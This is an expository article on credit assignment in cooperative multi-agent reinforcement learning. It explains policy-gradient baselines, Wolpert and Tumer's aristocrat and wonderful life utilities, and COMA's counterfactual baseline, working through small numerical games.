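# The aristocrat utility and counterfactual baselines in cooperative multi-agent policy gradients

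## Team rewards, policy gradients and critics

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to maximise a single shared reward. Because this team reward depends on what every agent did, each agent has to work out how much its own action contributed in order to improve. This problem is called credit assignment. One way to assign credit is the aristocrat utility, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer defined in 2001. It compares the team reward with the average reward the team would have received if one agent had drawn its action again while the others kept theirs. The counterfactual baselines in later training methods use the same comparison.

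Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of traffic lights. Each signal decides for itself when to change, while success is measured by the total traffic through all the junctions. Pipelines of language models and tool-using agents now have the same structure, and they are one of the settings considered in *COSAC* (2026), a paper on teams whose members act in a fixed order.

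### The cooperative setting

The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Amato (2026) sets out in full in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The world is in some state $s$, which the agents may see only in part. At each step, every agent $i$ simultaneously picks an action $a_i$. The state and the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ determine the team reward $R(s,a)$ and the probability of each possible next state, and every agent then receives its own local observation. The aim is to maximise the expected return, where the return is the sum of team rewards over a whole run (an episode), usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

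An agent's policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each of its actions given what it has observed so far. Most papers write this as $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$, as if every agent saw the state $s$. When an agent does not see the state, its history of observations and actions replaces $s$. The probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities, because each agent chooses its action without knowing what the others will choose.

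That product form rules out some joint policies. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues give an example in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, in which one controller picks the drink and another the food. The best diet is vodka with pickles a tenth of the time and milk with cereal otherwise. Two controllers that randomise separately cannot produce this diet, because they will sometimes serve vodka with cereal.

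One could avoid this by treating the team as a single agent that picks the whole joint action. But ten agents with five actions each already have almost ten million joint actions, and such a controller needs every agent's observations at every step, even after training. The usual compromise is centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any available information, including every agent's observations and actions and even the true state. Afterwards, each agent follows its own policy using only its own observations. The critics and other extra components in the methods that follow are used only during training.

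### The policy gradient

A policy gradient method changes the parameters $\theta_i$ of each agent's policy (the weights of a neural network, say) by small steps in the direction that raises the expected return $J$. For agent $i$ in a team that direction is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, Q(s,a)\; \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \,\Big],$$

where the average runs over the states and joint actions that the team's current policies produce. (The exact formula also discounts later steps, a factor that implementations commonly drop.)

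The first factor, the joint action value $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return if the team plays $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policies. The second factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is called the score function, and it points in the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more likely. Each sample therefore moves agent $i$'s policy towards the action it took, or away from it if $Q(s,a)$ is negative, by an amount proportional to the size of $Q(s,a)$. The logarithm appears because the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ turns a sum over every possible action into an average over the actions the agents took, which can be computed without a model of the environment.

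The learner does not know $Q$. The oldest solution is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It replaces $Q$ with the return that followed the action in a single episode. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this a one-sample approximation of the action value. The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy.

The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under the current policies, which equals the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the joint actions those policies produce. The advantage $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ measures how much better a joint action is than the team's average play. Replacing $Q$ with the advantage in the formula leaves the expected gradient unchanged and usually makes the samples much less noisy.

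Here $V(s)$ is a baseline, which the learner subtracts from the return to reduce noise. A baseline does not bias the policy gradient as long as it does not depend on the agent's own action. The crudest choice is the average reward over the sampled episodes, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists alongside a learned state value. In a team, agent $i$'s baseline may also depend on $a_{-i}$, the actions of all the other agents, and the aristocrat utility uses this freedom.

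A critic is a learned estimate of one of these value functions, and the policy it helps to train is the actor. Critics usually learn by temporal differences. After each step, the update moves the estimate for the old state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. This allows learning before the episode ends and reduces the variance further, but it introduces bias for as long as the critic is wrong. A centralised critic estimates the joint action value and takes all the agents' actions as input. Amato stresses that it still estimates the value of the decentralised policies, and warns that a critic whose only other input is the state, without the agents' histories, can be badly wrong when the agents see only part of the world.

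The formula averages over what the *current* policies do. Data that those policies have just gathered are on-policy. Off-policy data come from other policies, written $\beta_i$, most often older versions of the same agents, whose experience is stored in a replay buffer. Reusing such data greatly reduces the amount of new experience the agents need, but the data reflect the team's earlier policies rather than its current ones.

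*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) points out that this problem is worse when several agents learn at once. To each agent, the others are part of the environment. When their policies change, the same action in the same state leads to different results, so the agent's old records become misleading. Records that include every agent's action avoid this, because the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and the joint action, don't depend on the policies that produced that action. The paper gives this as a main reason for its centralised critic.

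### Credit in a two-agent game

Agents can learn from a shared reward even when none of them knows what the others did. Peshkin and colleagues proved that if every agent follows its own policy gradient on the shared reward, and all of them learn at the same time, their updates are identical at every step to those of one central learner following the joint gradient. The short proof uses the fact that the log of a product of policies is a sum of logs, and agent $i$'s parameters appear in only one of the terms.

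So the shared reward does not point the agents in the wrong direction on average, though they may still settle on a poor joint policy. In a game that Peshkin and colleagues borrow from Craig Boutilier, the first agent chooses between a safe 5 for the team and a branch that pays 10 if the two agents then match and −10 if they do not. While the second agent plays roughly at random, the safe branch is better, and once the first agent always takes it, the second has no reason to prefer any action. Better credit assignment does not fix this. The problem with the shared reward is in the individual samples, as a very small game shows.

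In a one-step game with a single state, two agents each choose 0 or 1. The joint action value is therefore the team reward. Both agents start by playing 0 and 1 with equal probability, so all four outcomes are equally likely and the average reward is 5.5. Agent 1 has a single parameter, the log-odds of playing 1, so its score is +0.5 when it plays 1 and −0.5 when it plays 0. The last column below shows this score times (reward − 5.5).

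| Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays | Team reward | Reward minus average | Gradient sample for agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | +4.5 | +2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −3.5 | +1.75 |

Action 1 is always better for agent 1. It raises the reward from 6 to 10 when the partner plays 1, and from 2 to 4 when the partner plays 0. A positive gradient sample therefore pushes the policy in the right direction, but two of the four samples are negative. When agent 1 plays 1 and its partner plays 0, the reward is 1.5 below average, so the update discourages the better action. When agent 1 plays 0 and its partner plays 1, the reward is 0.5 above average, so the update encourages the worse action. In both cases, the effect of the partner's choice on the reward outweighs that of agent 1's own.

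The four samples average 0.75, which is the true gradient, so agent 1 can estimate it accurately by averaging over enough episodes. The baseline reduces the variance of the samples from about 9.2 to about 1.6. A better critic for the state value could not reduce it further, because 5.5 is already the exact state value. All of the remaining variance comes from agent 2's coin toss. Averaged over that toss, agent 1's two actions are worth 7 and 4 (their marginal action values). If agent 1 could use those values in place of the raw reward, every sample would be exactly 0.75.

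For agent 2, however, the same calculation gives a positive sample in all four rows. Agent 2's action changes the reward by 4 or 6, compared with 2 or 4 for agent 1, and that is enough to keep the sign right. The noise hurts agents whose own effect is small compared with that of the other agents, which is the case for nearly every agent in a large team.

### Why the noise grows with the team

Suppose agent 1's better action adds 3 to the team reward, and agent 1 now has a hundred partners, each tossing a coin and adding 4 whenever it comes up 1. Agent 1's choice still moves the reward only 1.5 above or below its average, while the partners' coins together move it with a standard deviation of 20. Because the variances of the coins add up, agent 1 needs a hundred times as many episodes to estimate its gradient as accurately as it would with one such partner.

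A general version of this sum appears in Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. They compare two estimates of agent $i$'s gradient, one that multiplies the score by the joint action value and one that uses agent $i$'s marginal action value instead. Both are right on average. The first has the larger variance, and the excess is at most

$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\varepsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2},$$

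where $n$ is the number of agents, $B_i$ is the greatest length of agent $i$'s score, and $\varepsilon$ is the most by which any single agent's action can depart from the average over that agent's own choices. This is an upper limit, and a team whose members hardly affect the reward may stay far below it. It is not a loose one, though: the game with a hundred coin-tossing partners meets it exactly.

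Lowe and colleagues have a more dramatic result. In their example, $N$ agents each play 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the chance that a single-sample gradient points the right way is $0.5^N$, which is less than one in a thousand for ten agents. Their proposition defines the reward as 1 whenever all the actions agree, but the true gradient at the starting point is zero under that rule. The proof instead uses a reward that is given only when every agent plays 1. In that game, any other sample has a reward of 0, so its gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change. Lowe and colleagues note that the variance of the gradient shrinks as agents are added. The signal-to-noise ratio still gets worse, because the true gradient shrinks faster than the noise. The example shows how hard it is to find a rare team reward at least as much as it shows how hard it is to assign credit.

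Bagnell and Ng proved in 2005 that, whatever the method, the number of trials needed to learn from a team reward alone can grow with the number of agents. Their game has one state, one step and two actions per agent. One of each agent's actions earns a local reward of 1 and the other earns 0, but the learner sees only the average over all $n$ agents. That average can take only $n+1$ values, so $m$ trials can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ different records, and a deterministic learner can end up with at most that many policies. There are $2^n$ ways to assign the right actions, so unless $m$ grows at least roughly as fast as $n/\log n$, the learner will fail on some assignment. A similar argument covers learners that randomise.

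Bagnell and Ng give a figure on the order of 100,000 days of experience for 100,000 traffic lights. With the omitted constant and logarithm included, their formula guarantees a minimum of only about 2,800 days, which is still more than seven years. They show that the number of trials need grow only with the logarithm of $n$ if the learner can see each agent's local reward, each agent directly affects only a few neighbours, and the policy explores well enough.

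The limit applies both to REINFORCE and to a centralised critic that learns only from team rewards. A good baseline can remove noise that a crude one leaves in, but in the worst case it cannot extract more information from a trial than the team reward contains. The limit does not apply when the designer knows the reward function and can compute what the team would have received for actions nobody took, because this provides information beyond the team reward.

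## How Wolpert and Tumer derived the aristocrat utility

Wolpert and Tumer, both then at NASA's Ames Research Center, derived the aristocrat utility (AU) while working on a design problem, not on policy gradients. In this problem, a designer has a team of agents, each running some learning algorithm, and chooses each agent's reward. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), they asked which rewards would make the team reward rise as each agent pursues its own. The paper was reprinted in 2002, so later papers cite it under either year.

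Each agent $i$ tries to maximise its private utility, $U_i(a)$. The agents repeatedly play a one-step game, so the team reward, $R(a)$, doesn't depend on a state. Wolpert and Tumer wanted to avoid modelling the system in detail, which they thought was usually impossible for a very large one. They assume only that each agent is fairly good at increasing whatever private utility it is given.

Wolpert and Tumer grade an agent's action by the fraction of its possible actions that would have done no better, given what the other agents did. They call this fraction the agent's intelligence, and it can be computed for either the private utility or the team reward. For the team reward to end up high, three conditions must hold. Each agent must score well on its private utility. Actions that score well on the private utility must also score well on the team reward. Finally, the team must not be stuck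 at a poor local maximum, which can happen even when every agent scores well on the team reward. The choice of private utilities mainly affects the first two conditions. Wolpert and Tumer leave the third to search methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accept a worse solution in order to keep exploring.

### Factored utilities and opacity

A private utility is factored if it ranks the agent's own actions exactly as the team reward does, whatever the others are doing. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter account of the same research, write this as an inequality. In the notation used here it is

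$$U_i(a_i,a_{-i}) \ge U_i(a_i',a_{-i}) \iff R(a_i,a_{-i}) \ge R(a_i',a_{-i})$$

for all $a_i$, $a_i'$ and $a_{-i}$. Only the ranking matters. The utility may stretch or shift the team reward differently for each $a_{-i}$, as long as a higher team reward still means a higher utility.

If every agent's utility is factored and the team reaches a joint action where no agent can raise its own utility by changing its action alone, then no agent can raise the team reward that way either. Wolpert (2003) proves this in *Theory of Collective Intelligence* and points out that several agents changing their actions together might still raise the team reward. So a team with factored utilities can still settle on a poor joint policy, just as it can with the shared reward.

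The simplest factored utility is the team reward itself, handed to everyone. Its weakness is that each agent's own effect is hard to see in it, and opacity measures how hard:

$$\Omega_i(U;a) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{a'}\!\left[\frac{\big|\,U(a_i,a_{-i})-U(a_i,a_{-i}')\,\big|}{\big|\,U(a_i,a_{-i})-U(a_i',a_{-i})\,\big|}\right].$$

The average is over alternative joint actions $a'$, with weights that depend on how the agents behave. The numerator is the change in the utility when the other agents switch to $a_{-i}'$ and agent $i$ keeps its action. The denominator is the change when only agent $i$ switches to $a_i'$.

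In the two-agent game of the previous section, when both agents play 1, a switch by agent 2 changes the team reward by 6 and a switch by agent 1 changes it by 4, so the ratio for agent 1 is 1.5. With the hundred coin-tossing partners, a switch by agent 1 changes the reward by 3, while redrawing all the partners' coins changes it by about 23 on average. The ratio is then about 7.5, and it grows with the square root of the number of partners. Wolpert and Tumer compare the team reward to stock options. Options tie an employee's pay to the company's results, so they are factored, but they work better in small companies, where employees can see their own effect on the share price.

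Wolpert and Tumer also prove a bound that relates opacity to intelligence. Low expected opacity guarantees a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for agents to do well by their own utilities.

### The derivation

Ideally, an agent's utility would have zero opacity and depend only on the agent's own action. In general, no factored utility has this property. For example, if two agents earn a reward only when their actions match, agent 1's better action depends on what agent 2 does. A utility that depends only on agent 1's action must therefore give the wrong ranking of agent 1's actions for one of agent 2's choices.

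So the task is to find a factored utility whose opacity is as low as possible. Wolpert and Tumer look among the difference utilities,

$$U_i(a) = R(a) - D_i(a_{-i}),$$

where $D_i$ may be any function of the other agents' actions. Every difference utility is factored, because $D_i$ takes the same value for both actions when agent $i$ compares two of them with $a_{-i}$ fixed. For the same reason $D_i$ cancels from the denominator of the opacity, which stays at $|R(a_i,a_{-i})-R(a_i',a_{-i})|$ whatever the designer subtracts. That leaves the numerator:

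$$\Big|\big[R(a_i,a_{-i})-R(a_i,a_{-i}')\big]-\big[D_i(a_{-i})-D_i(a_{-i}')\big]\Big|.$$

The opacity is small when $D_i$ rises and falls with the other agents' actions in the same way as the team reward. In the example with a hundred coin-tossing partners, $D_i$ can subtract 4 for every coin that came up 1. This leaves agent 1 with 3 for the better action and 0 for the worse, whatever the coins show, so the opacity is zero.

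In the two-agent game a perfect match is impossible. When agent 2 switches from 0 to 1, the team reward rises by 6 if agent 1 is playing 1 and by 4 if agent 1 is playing 0, and $D_i$ has to rise by the same amount in both cases. The natural compromise is to average over agent 1's own actions, which gives 5. In general, the compromise is the expected team reward given what the others did,

$$D_i(a_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_{-i}] = \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\,R(a_i',a_{-i}),$$

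and the difference utility that results is the aristocrat utility:

$$\mathrm{AU}_i(a) = R(a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\,R(a_i',a_{-i}).$$

According to Wolpert and Tumer, this choice minimises the expected opacity over all difference utilities, up to an added constant, under "usually benign approximations". The two-agent game shows that the approximations matter. If both agents play at random and we count only the alternatives in which both switch, the team reward has an expected opacity of 1.875 for agent 1. The AU reduces this to 0.375, but so does any $D_i$ that rises by between 4 and 6 when agent 2 switches from 0 to 1, because the average of absolute differences is the same for all of them.

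Squared differences do separate them, and they make the result exact. Let $b(a_{-i})$ be any term that does not depend on agent $i$'s own action. For fixed $a_{-i}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2 \mid a_{-i}\big] = \mathrm{Var}(R \mid a_{-i}) + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid a_{-i}]-b\big)^2 .$$

The variance does not depend on $b$, and the last term is zero only if $b$ is the conditional expectation, so subtracting that expectation gives the utility the smallest possible mean square. It also fixes the constant that opacity does not determine, so that the AU averages zero over the agent's own policy whatever the other agents do.

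Wolpert later replaced opacity with a measure called learnability, which uses squares from the start. For two of agent $i$'s actions, $a_i$ and $a_i'$, it is

$$\Lambda_i(U) = \frac{\big|\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a_i]-\mathbb{E}[U \mid a_i']\,\big|}{\sqrt{\sum_{x} f(x)\,\mathrm{Var}(U \mid a_i = x)}} .$$

The means and variances come from uncertainty about the other agents' actions, and $f$ is a set of weights on agent $i$'s own actions. High learnability means that switching actions makes a difference that stands out from the noise. Once more $D_i$ cancels from the comparison of the two actions, this time in the numerator. If the others choose independently of agent $i$, the sum under the square root splits in two:

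$$\sum_x f(x)\,\mathrm{Var}(R-D_i \mid a_i = x) = \sum_x f(x)\,\mathrm{Var}(R-\bar R \mid a_i = x) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar R-D_i),$$

where $\bar R(a_{-i})=\sum_x f(x)R(x,a_{-i})$. The last term vanishes only when $D_i$ equals $\bar R$ up to a constant, and the result is the AU again, with the weights $f$ in place of the policy.

Wolpert adds two cautions to this theorem. Although the AU is the best difference utility, a factored utility that applies some nonlinear increasing function to the team reward may have even higher learnability. The AU may also do worse than the plain team reward in a system that badly violates the assumptions linking learnability to performance.

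### The self-consistency problem

In the two-agent game, if agent 2 plays 1, agent 1's two actions give team rewards of 10 and 6. When agent 1 chooses between them at random, the average is 8, so its AU is +2 for the better action and −2 for the worse. If agent 2 plays 0, the rewards are 4 and 2, the average is 3, and the AU is +1 or −1. The AU has the right sign in every case, whereas the team reward minus its overall average sometimes had the wrong one.

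These numbers hold only while agent 1 plays at random. Once it plays the better action nine times in ten, its average against a partner playing 1 is 9.6, and the AU of the better action falls from 2 to 0.4. Wolpert and Tumer describe this as a self-consistency problem. The AU depends on the agent's policy, so when an agent works out the AU for its current probabilities and starts to pursue it, its policy changes and the utility it is pursuing is no longer its AU.

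The utility remains factored because it ranks the actions correctly at any one moment. Problems arise when a learner compares values from different moments. Suppose an agent has three actions that earn the team 10, 8 and 0, with everyone else's actions fixed. While the agent chooses at random, the average team reward is 6 and the AUs are +4, +2 and −6. Once it has settled on the best action, the average is close to 10 and that action's AU is close to 0. If the agent keeps a running average of the AU for each action, its estimate for the best action falls toward 0 while its estimate for the second best stays at the old +2. It then switches to the worse action until new experience corrects the estimates. Policy gradient methods avoid this by recomputing the average reward from the current policy at every update, but the learners used in 2001 kept running averages.

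Wolpert and Tumer say there are ways around the problem, but they thought it easier in practice to give each agent a utility that does not depend on its own probabilities.

### The wonderful life utility

They already had one. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, had defined the wonderful life utility (WLU), which replaces the agent's action with a fixed default $c_i$ and subtracts the team reward that would have followed:

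$$\mathrm{WLU}_i(a) = R(a) - R(c_i,a_{-i}).$$

They call this replacement clamping. The utility is named after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born. If the default is a null action, the WLU is the change in team reward due to the agent's presence. It is a difference utility, so it is factored for every choice of default. Computing it takes only one extra evaluation of the team reward, whereas the AU takes one for each action the agent might have taken.

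With 0 as agent 1's default action, the two-agent game gives these values while agent 1 plays at random:

| Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays | Team reward | AU of agent 1 | WLU of agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | +2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | +1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

For each of agent 2's actions, the gap in value between agent 1's two actions is the same under all three utilities. The utilities differ in how much their values change with agent 2's action. With equal weights on agent 1's two actions and agent 2 playing at random, agent 1's learnability is about 1.2 for the team reward, 4.2 for the WLU and 6 for the AU. Most of the gain over the team reward comes from subtracting any sensible counterfactual, and the rest comes from using the AU's counterfactual in particular.

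Wolpert notes that if the default action in the wonderful life utility (WLU) is one the agent could take, the WLU is an aristocrat utility (AU) with all the weight $f$ on that action. A default near the agent's typical behaviour should therefore do better than an arbitrary one, which led Wolpert and Tumer to clamp to an average action.

To do so, they write an action as a list of zeros with a single 1. An agent with three possible actions that takes the third plays (0, 0, 1). Clamping to null replaces this with (0, 0, 0), and clamping to the average of a uniform policy replaces it with (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). No agent could play a third of each action, but the formula for the team reward can often be evaluated with these fractions. The subtracted term is then the reward of the average action, whereas the AU subtracts the average of the rewards. Using the reward of the average action instead is a mean-field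 approximation, named after the practice in physics of replacing a fluctuating quantity with its mean. It is exact when the team reward is linear in the agent's own action, as in the two-agent game, where the reward is $2+2a_1+4a_2+2a_1a_2$. Setting $a_1$ to one half gives 8 or 3, depending on $a_2$, and these are the same averages that the AU subtracts.

Clamping to null has a counterpart in economics, the Groves mechanism, which pays people according to their effect on everybody else. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, discuss this link and a less exact one to the AGV–Arrow mechanism. That mechanism averages over the other players' actions while holding one's own fixed, whereas the AU does the reverse.

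### The bar experiments

Wolpert and Tumer tested these ideas on a version of the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol problem, in which people decide each week whether to visit a bar that is no fun when it is crowded. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (2000), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, had already stretched it to seven nights, with each agent choosing one night a week. In the 2001 version every agent has seven possible moves, each a fixed set of nights to attend. The number of nights in a set is the same for all agents and ranges from one to six across the experiments. The week's team reward is

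$$R(a)=\sum_{k=1}^{7} x_k\,e^{-x_k/c},$$

where $x_k$ is the attendance on night $k$. Each night is worth most when exactly $c$ agents turn up.

When 60 agents each attend one night and $c=3$, there are far too many agents for the bar. Spreading them evenly across the seven nights gives a team reward of about 3.4. The best arrangement gives about 6.6 by sending three agents to each of six nights and the other 42 to the seventh, which adds almost nothing.

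A factored utility can keep agents in this lopsided arrangement. An agent on the packed night has a null-clamped WLU of almost zero. If it moved to a night with three people, its WLU would be about −0.05, because it would reduce the others' shares of that night's value by slightly more in total than the share it received, so it does best to stay. An agent that received only its own share of the night's value would move.

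Wolpert and Tumer deliberately used simple learners. Each agent estimated the value of each of its seven moves by averaging the utilities it had received for that move, with more weight on recent weeks. It then chose a move at random, favouring those with higher estimates, and a "temperature" setting controlled how strongly it favoured them. As private utilities, Wolpert and Tumer compared the team reward and three versions of the WLU, each with a different default action. The defaults were staying at home, attending all seven nights, and the average action, which is fractional attendance every night (one seventh of each night when agents pick a single night).

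When agents attended one night each, teams that used the average-action WLU quickly reached the optimum. Clamping to staying at home gave quite good results, while clamping to attending every night did poorly, and so did the team reward. Varying the number of nights showed that the choice of default was responsible:

| Private utility | Result as the number of nights goes from one to six |
|---|---|
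| WLU, average action | Performs well throughout |
| WLU, staying at home | Slight decline, and always below the average action |
| WLU, attending every night | Poor at first, level with the average action at six nights |
| Team reward | Poor throughout, with a marked decline |

The third row supports the theory most clearly. When an agent attends six nights, its average action is six sevenths of every night, which is nearly the same as attending all seven. As the theory predicts, attending every night went from a bad default to a good one when it came close to the agent's average behaviour.

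As expected, the team reward worked adequately in teams of about 40 agents but did worse as teams grew to around 300. All three WLUs declined much less, though the amount depended on the default. The average-action WLU was also the least sensitive to temperature, and worked well until the temperature was so high that agents chose almost at random. The team reward's poor results were not due to an unsuitable temperature. *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* reports averages over 20 runs with 60 agents, using the best temperature for each utility, which was 0.01 to 0.02 for the WLUs and 0.1 to 0.2 for the team reward.

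None of these runs used the aristocrat utility (AU) itself. To avoid the self-consistency problem, Wolpert and Tumer replaced the average reward with the reward of the average action, and each agent's actual policy with a uniform one. The first substitution, a mean-field approximation, makes little difference here. On a night that three other agents attend, the exact average under a uniform policy is 1.097 and the mean-field value is 1.102. The uniform policy is a much bigger departure, because agents in a good arrangement have settled on particular nights and no longer choose evenly. Wolpert and Tumer call it "clearly very crude". The experiments are therefore good evidence that subtracting a term near the agent's average behaviour works better than subtracting one far from it, and that both usually beat the raw team reward. They don't show whether the true AU, which follows each agent's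 changing policy, would have done better still.

### Later approximations and rewards over time

In a later paper, *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari report results for an "AU" version of their search algorithm, but this version also assumes a uniform policy and uses the mean-field value. Their clearest figures are for the WLU. In one problem, 20 agents each had to place one item so that the team used as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with the WLU were using 3.3 bins on average, compared with 7.8 for agents with the team reward.

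They also found a case where removing the agent is a bad default. A hundred agents each chose three of four music formats, and the team reward depended on prices and on whether neighbours had made the same choices. Clamping an agent to owning no formats, the choice closest to the Groves mechanism, worked far worse than clamping it to owning all four.

Tasks that last many steps raise a further difficulty, because an early action affects everything after it. The WLU depends on what the team would have earned had the agent acted differently at the start, so computing it seems to require rerunning the whole system for each agent. The 1999 approach avoids this by clamping both the agent's first action and every later quantity that the action affects.

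Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, found a more direct method for systems that evolve linearly. In these systems, an agent's first action adds a fixed pattern to the final state, scaled by the size of the action. One can subtract that pattern from the actual final state and evaluate the team reward on the result, without running the system again. In simulations with 50 agents, this worked better than using the team reward itself, even when the agents could observe only part of the system.

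Wolpert and Lawson also tried utilities that had very low opacity but were no longer factored, and these consistently outperformed the factored ones. Evidently, a clearer signal can be worth giving up some of the exact agreement with the team reward that the 2001 derivation requires.

Tumer and Agogino worked with agents that collect tokens of different values on a grid. They split the WLU of a whole episode into a reward for each step, which an ordinary reinforcement learner can use. In one of their examples, an agent picks up a token worth 10 that its partner would have reached one step later. It receives +10 for the first step and −10 for the second, a total of zero, because the team would have had the token anyway. If it instead collects a token worth 5 that nobody else would have reached, its total is 5. The agent learns to take the smaller token, and the team collects 15 instead of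 10.

The AU's average becomes impractical to compute over long episodes. An agent that chooses among four moves at each of ten steps has $4^{10}$ possible sequences, more than a million, and each requires a separate evaluation of the team reward. Tumer and Agogino therefore averaged over only the four moves available at the current step and gave each the same probability, which also avoided the self-consistency problem. Their experiments averaged the rewards of the agent's actual alternatives, which the bar experiments did not do.

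They ran it with 40 agents on a grid of 400 squares and with 100 agents on a grid of 1,024, using three layouts of tokens. The AU gave good solutions, far better than those from the team reward. But it did not beat the null-clamped WLU, and it did much worse than the WLU clamped to an average action, which came close to the optimum in many cases. Tumer and Agogino call their version of the AU "handicapped", and because it used only one step and a made-up policy in the average, the result is little evidence about the exact utility. It does show that the theoretical ranking may not hold under the approximations that make the AU practical to compute.

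Wolpert's later work moved towards gradients. In *Distributed Control by Lagrangian Steepest Descent*, Wolpert, Bieniawski and Bandari have each agent adjust its action probabilities directly, in small steps that improve the expected team objective plus a term that rewards randomness. In the simplest version, the agents hold their probabilities fixed while they gather a block of samples, then update them. Each block therefore comes from a known policy, and the purpose of a private utility is to make the estimated gradient less noisy.

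*Distributed Constrained Optimization with Semicoordinate Transformations* (2008) proves that a form of the AU gives the lowest variance of any difference utility in this setting. The weights in its average depend on how often each of the agent's actions occurred in the block of samples. The same paper describes the 2001 experiments as tests of an approximation to the AU.

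## The aristocrat utility as a policy-gradient baseline

In a policy gradient, the average that the aristocrat utility (AU) subtracts is a baseline. For tasks with many steps, the joint action value $Q(s,a)$ takes the place of the team reward:

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid s)\,Q(s,a_i',a_{-i}).$$

The sum is called a counterfactual baseline. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) built the training method COMA around it in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, and noted that $A_i$ has the same form as the AU. In a one-step game, $Q$ is the team reward and $A_i$ is exactly the AU, so we can keep using the two-agent game for examples.

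### Why the expected gradient stays the same

Let $b(s,a_{-i})$ be any baseline that depends on the state and the other agents' actions but not on agent $i$'s own. Subtracting it changes agent $i$'s expected gradient by the average of $b$ times the score. With $d(s)$ for how often the team visits state $s$, that average is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i\big]
&=\sum_s d(s)\sum_{a_{-i}}\sum_{a_i}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,b(s,a_{-i})\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\\
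&=\sum_s d(s)\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,b(s,a_{-i})\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\\
&=\sum_s d(s)\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,b(s,a_{-i})\sum_{a_i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\\
&=\sum_s d(s)\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,b(s,a_{-i})\;\nabla_{\theta_i}1 \;=\; 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first line, the probability of a joint action is a product because the agents choose independently. In the second, $b$ moves outside the sum over $a_i$ because it does not depend on $a_i$. The third line follows from the identity $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$. In the last line, agent $i$'s probabilities add up to 1 whatever its parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Foerster and colleagues give this proof for COMA, and Kuba and colleagues give it for continuous actions, with an integral in place of the sum.

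When the agents see only part of the world, each agent's policy depends on that agent's own history. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes the joint policy as a product of these local policies, and the same proof applies.

The AU is only guaranteed to give the correct expected gradient if the joint policy is a product of the agents' individual policies. If agent 2 in the two-agent game instead observes agent 1's action and always plays the opposite, the reward is 4 when agent 1 plays 1 and 6 when it plays 0. Agent 1 should therefore play 0, and its true gradient at even odds is −0.5. But the AU holds agent 2's action fixed, so it is +1 when agent 1 plays 1 and −2 when it plays 0. The corresponding gradient samples are +0.5 and +1, which average +0.75 and push agent 1 toward playing 1.

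In *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018) show that, for such cases, the baseline for one action may depend on another action only if the first does not influence the second. If agents act in turn and see earlier actions, an agent's baseline may use those actions but not later ones.

The proof also assumes that agent $i$'s actions are sampled from its current policy, which is not true of replayed data. The baseline $b$ does not have to be accurate, so a badly trained critic does not bias the gradient through $b$. Errors in the critic's estimate of $Q(s,a)$, from which $b$ is subtracted, do cause bias.

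### The self-consistency problem

The AU changes whenever the agent's policy changes, so the running averages of past utilities that the learners of 2001 kept went out of date. Foerster and colleagues point out that a policy gradient method avoids this problem, because the part of the AU that depends on the policy contributes nothing to the expected gradient.

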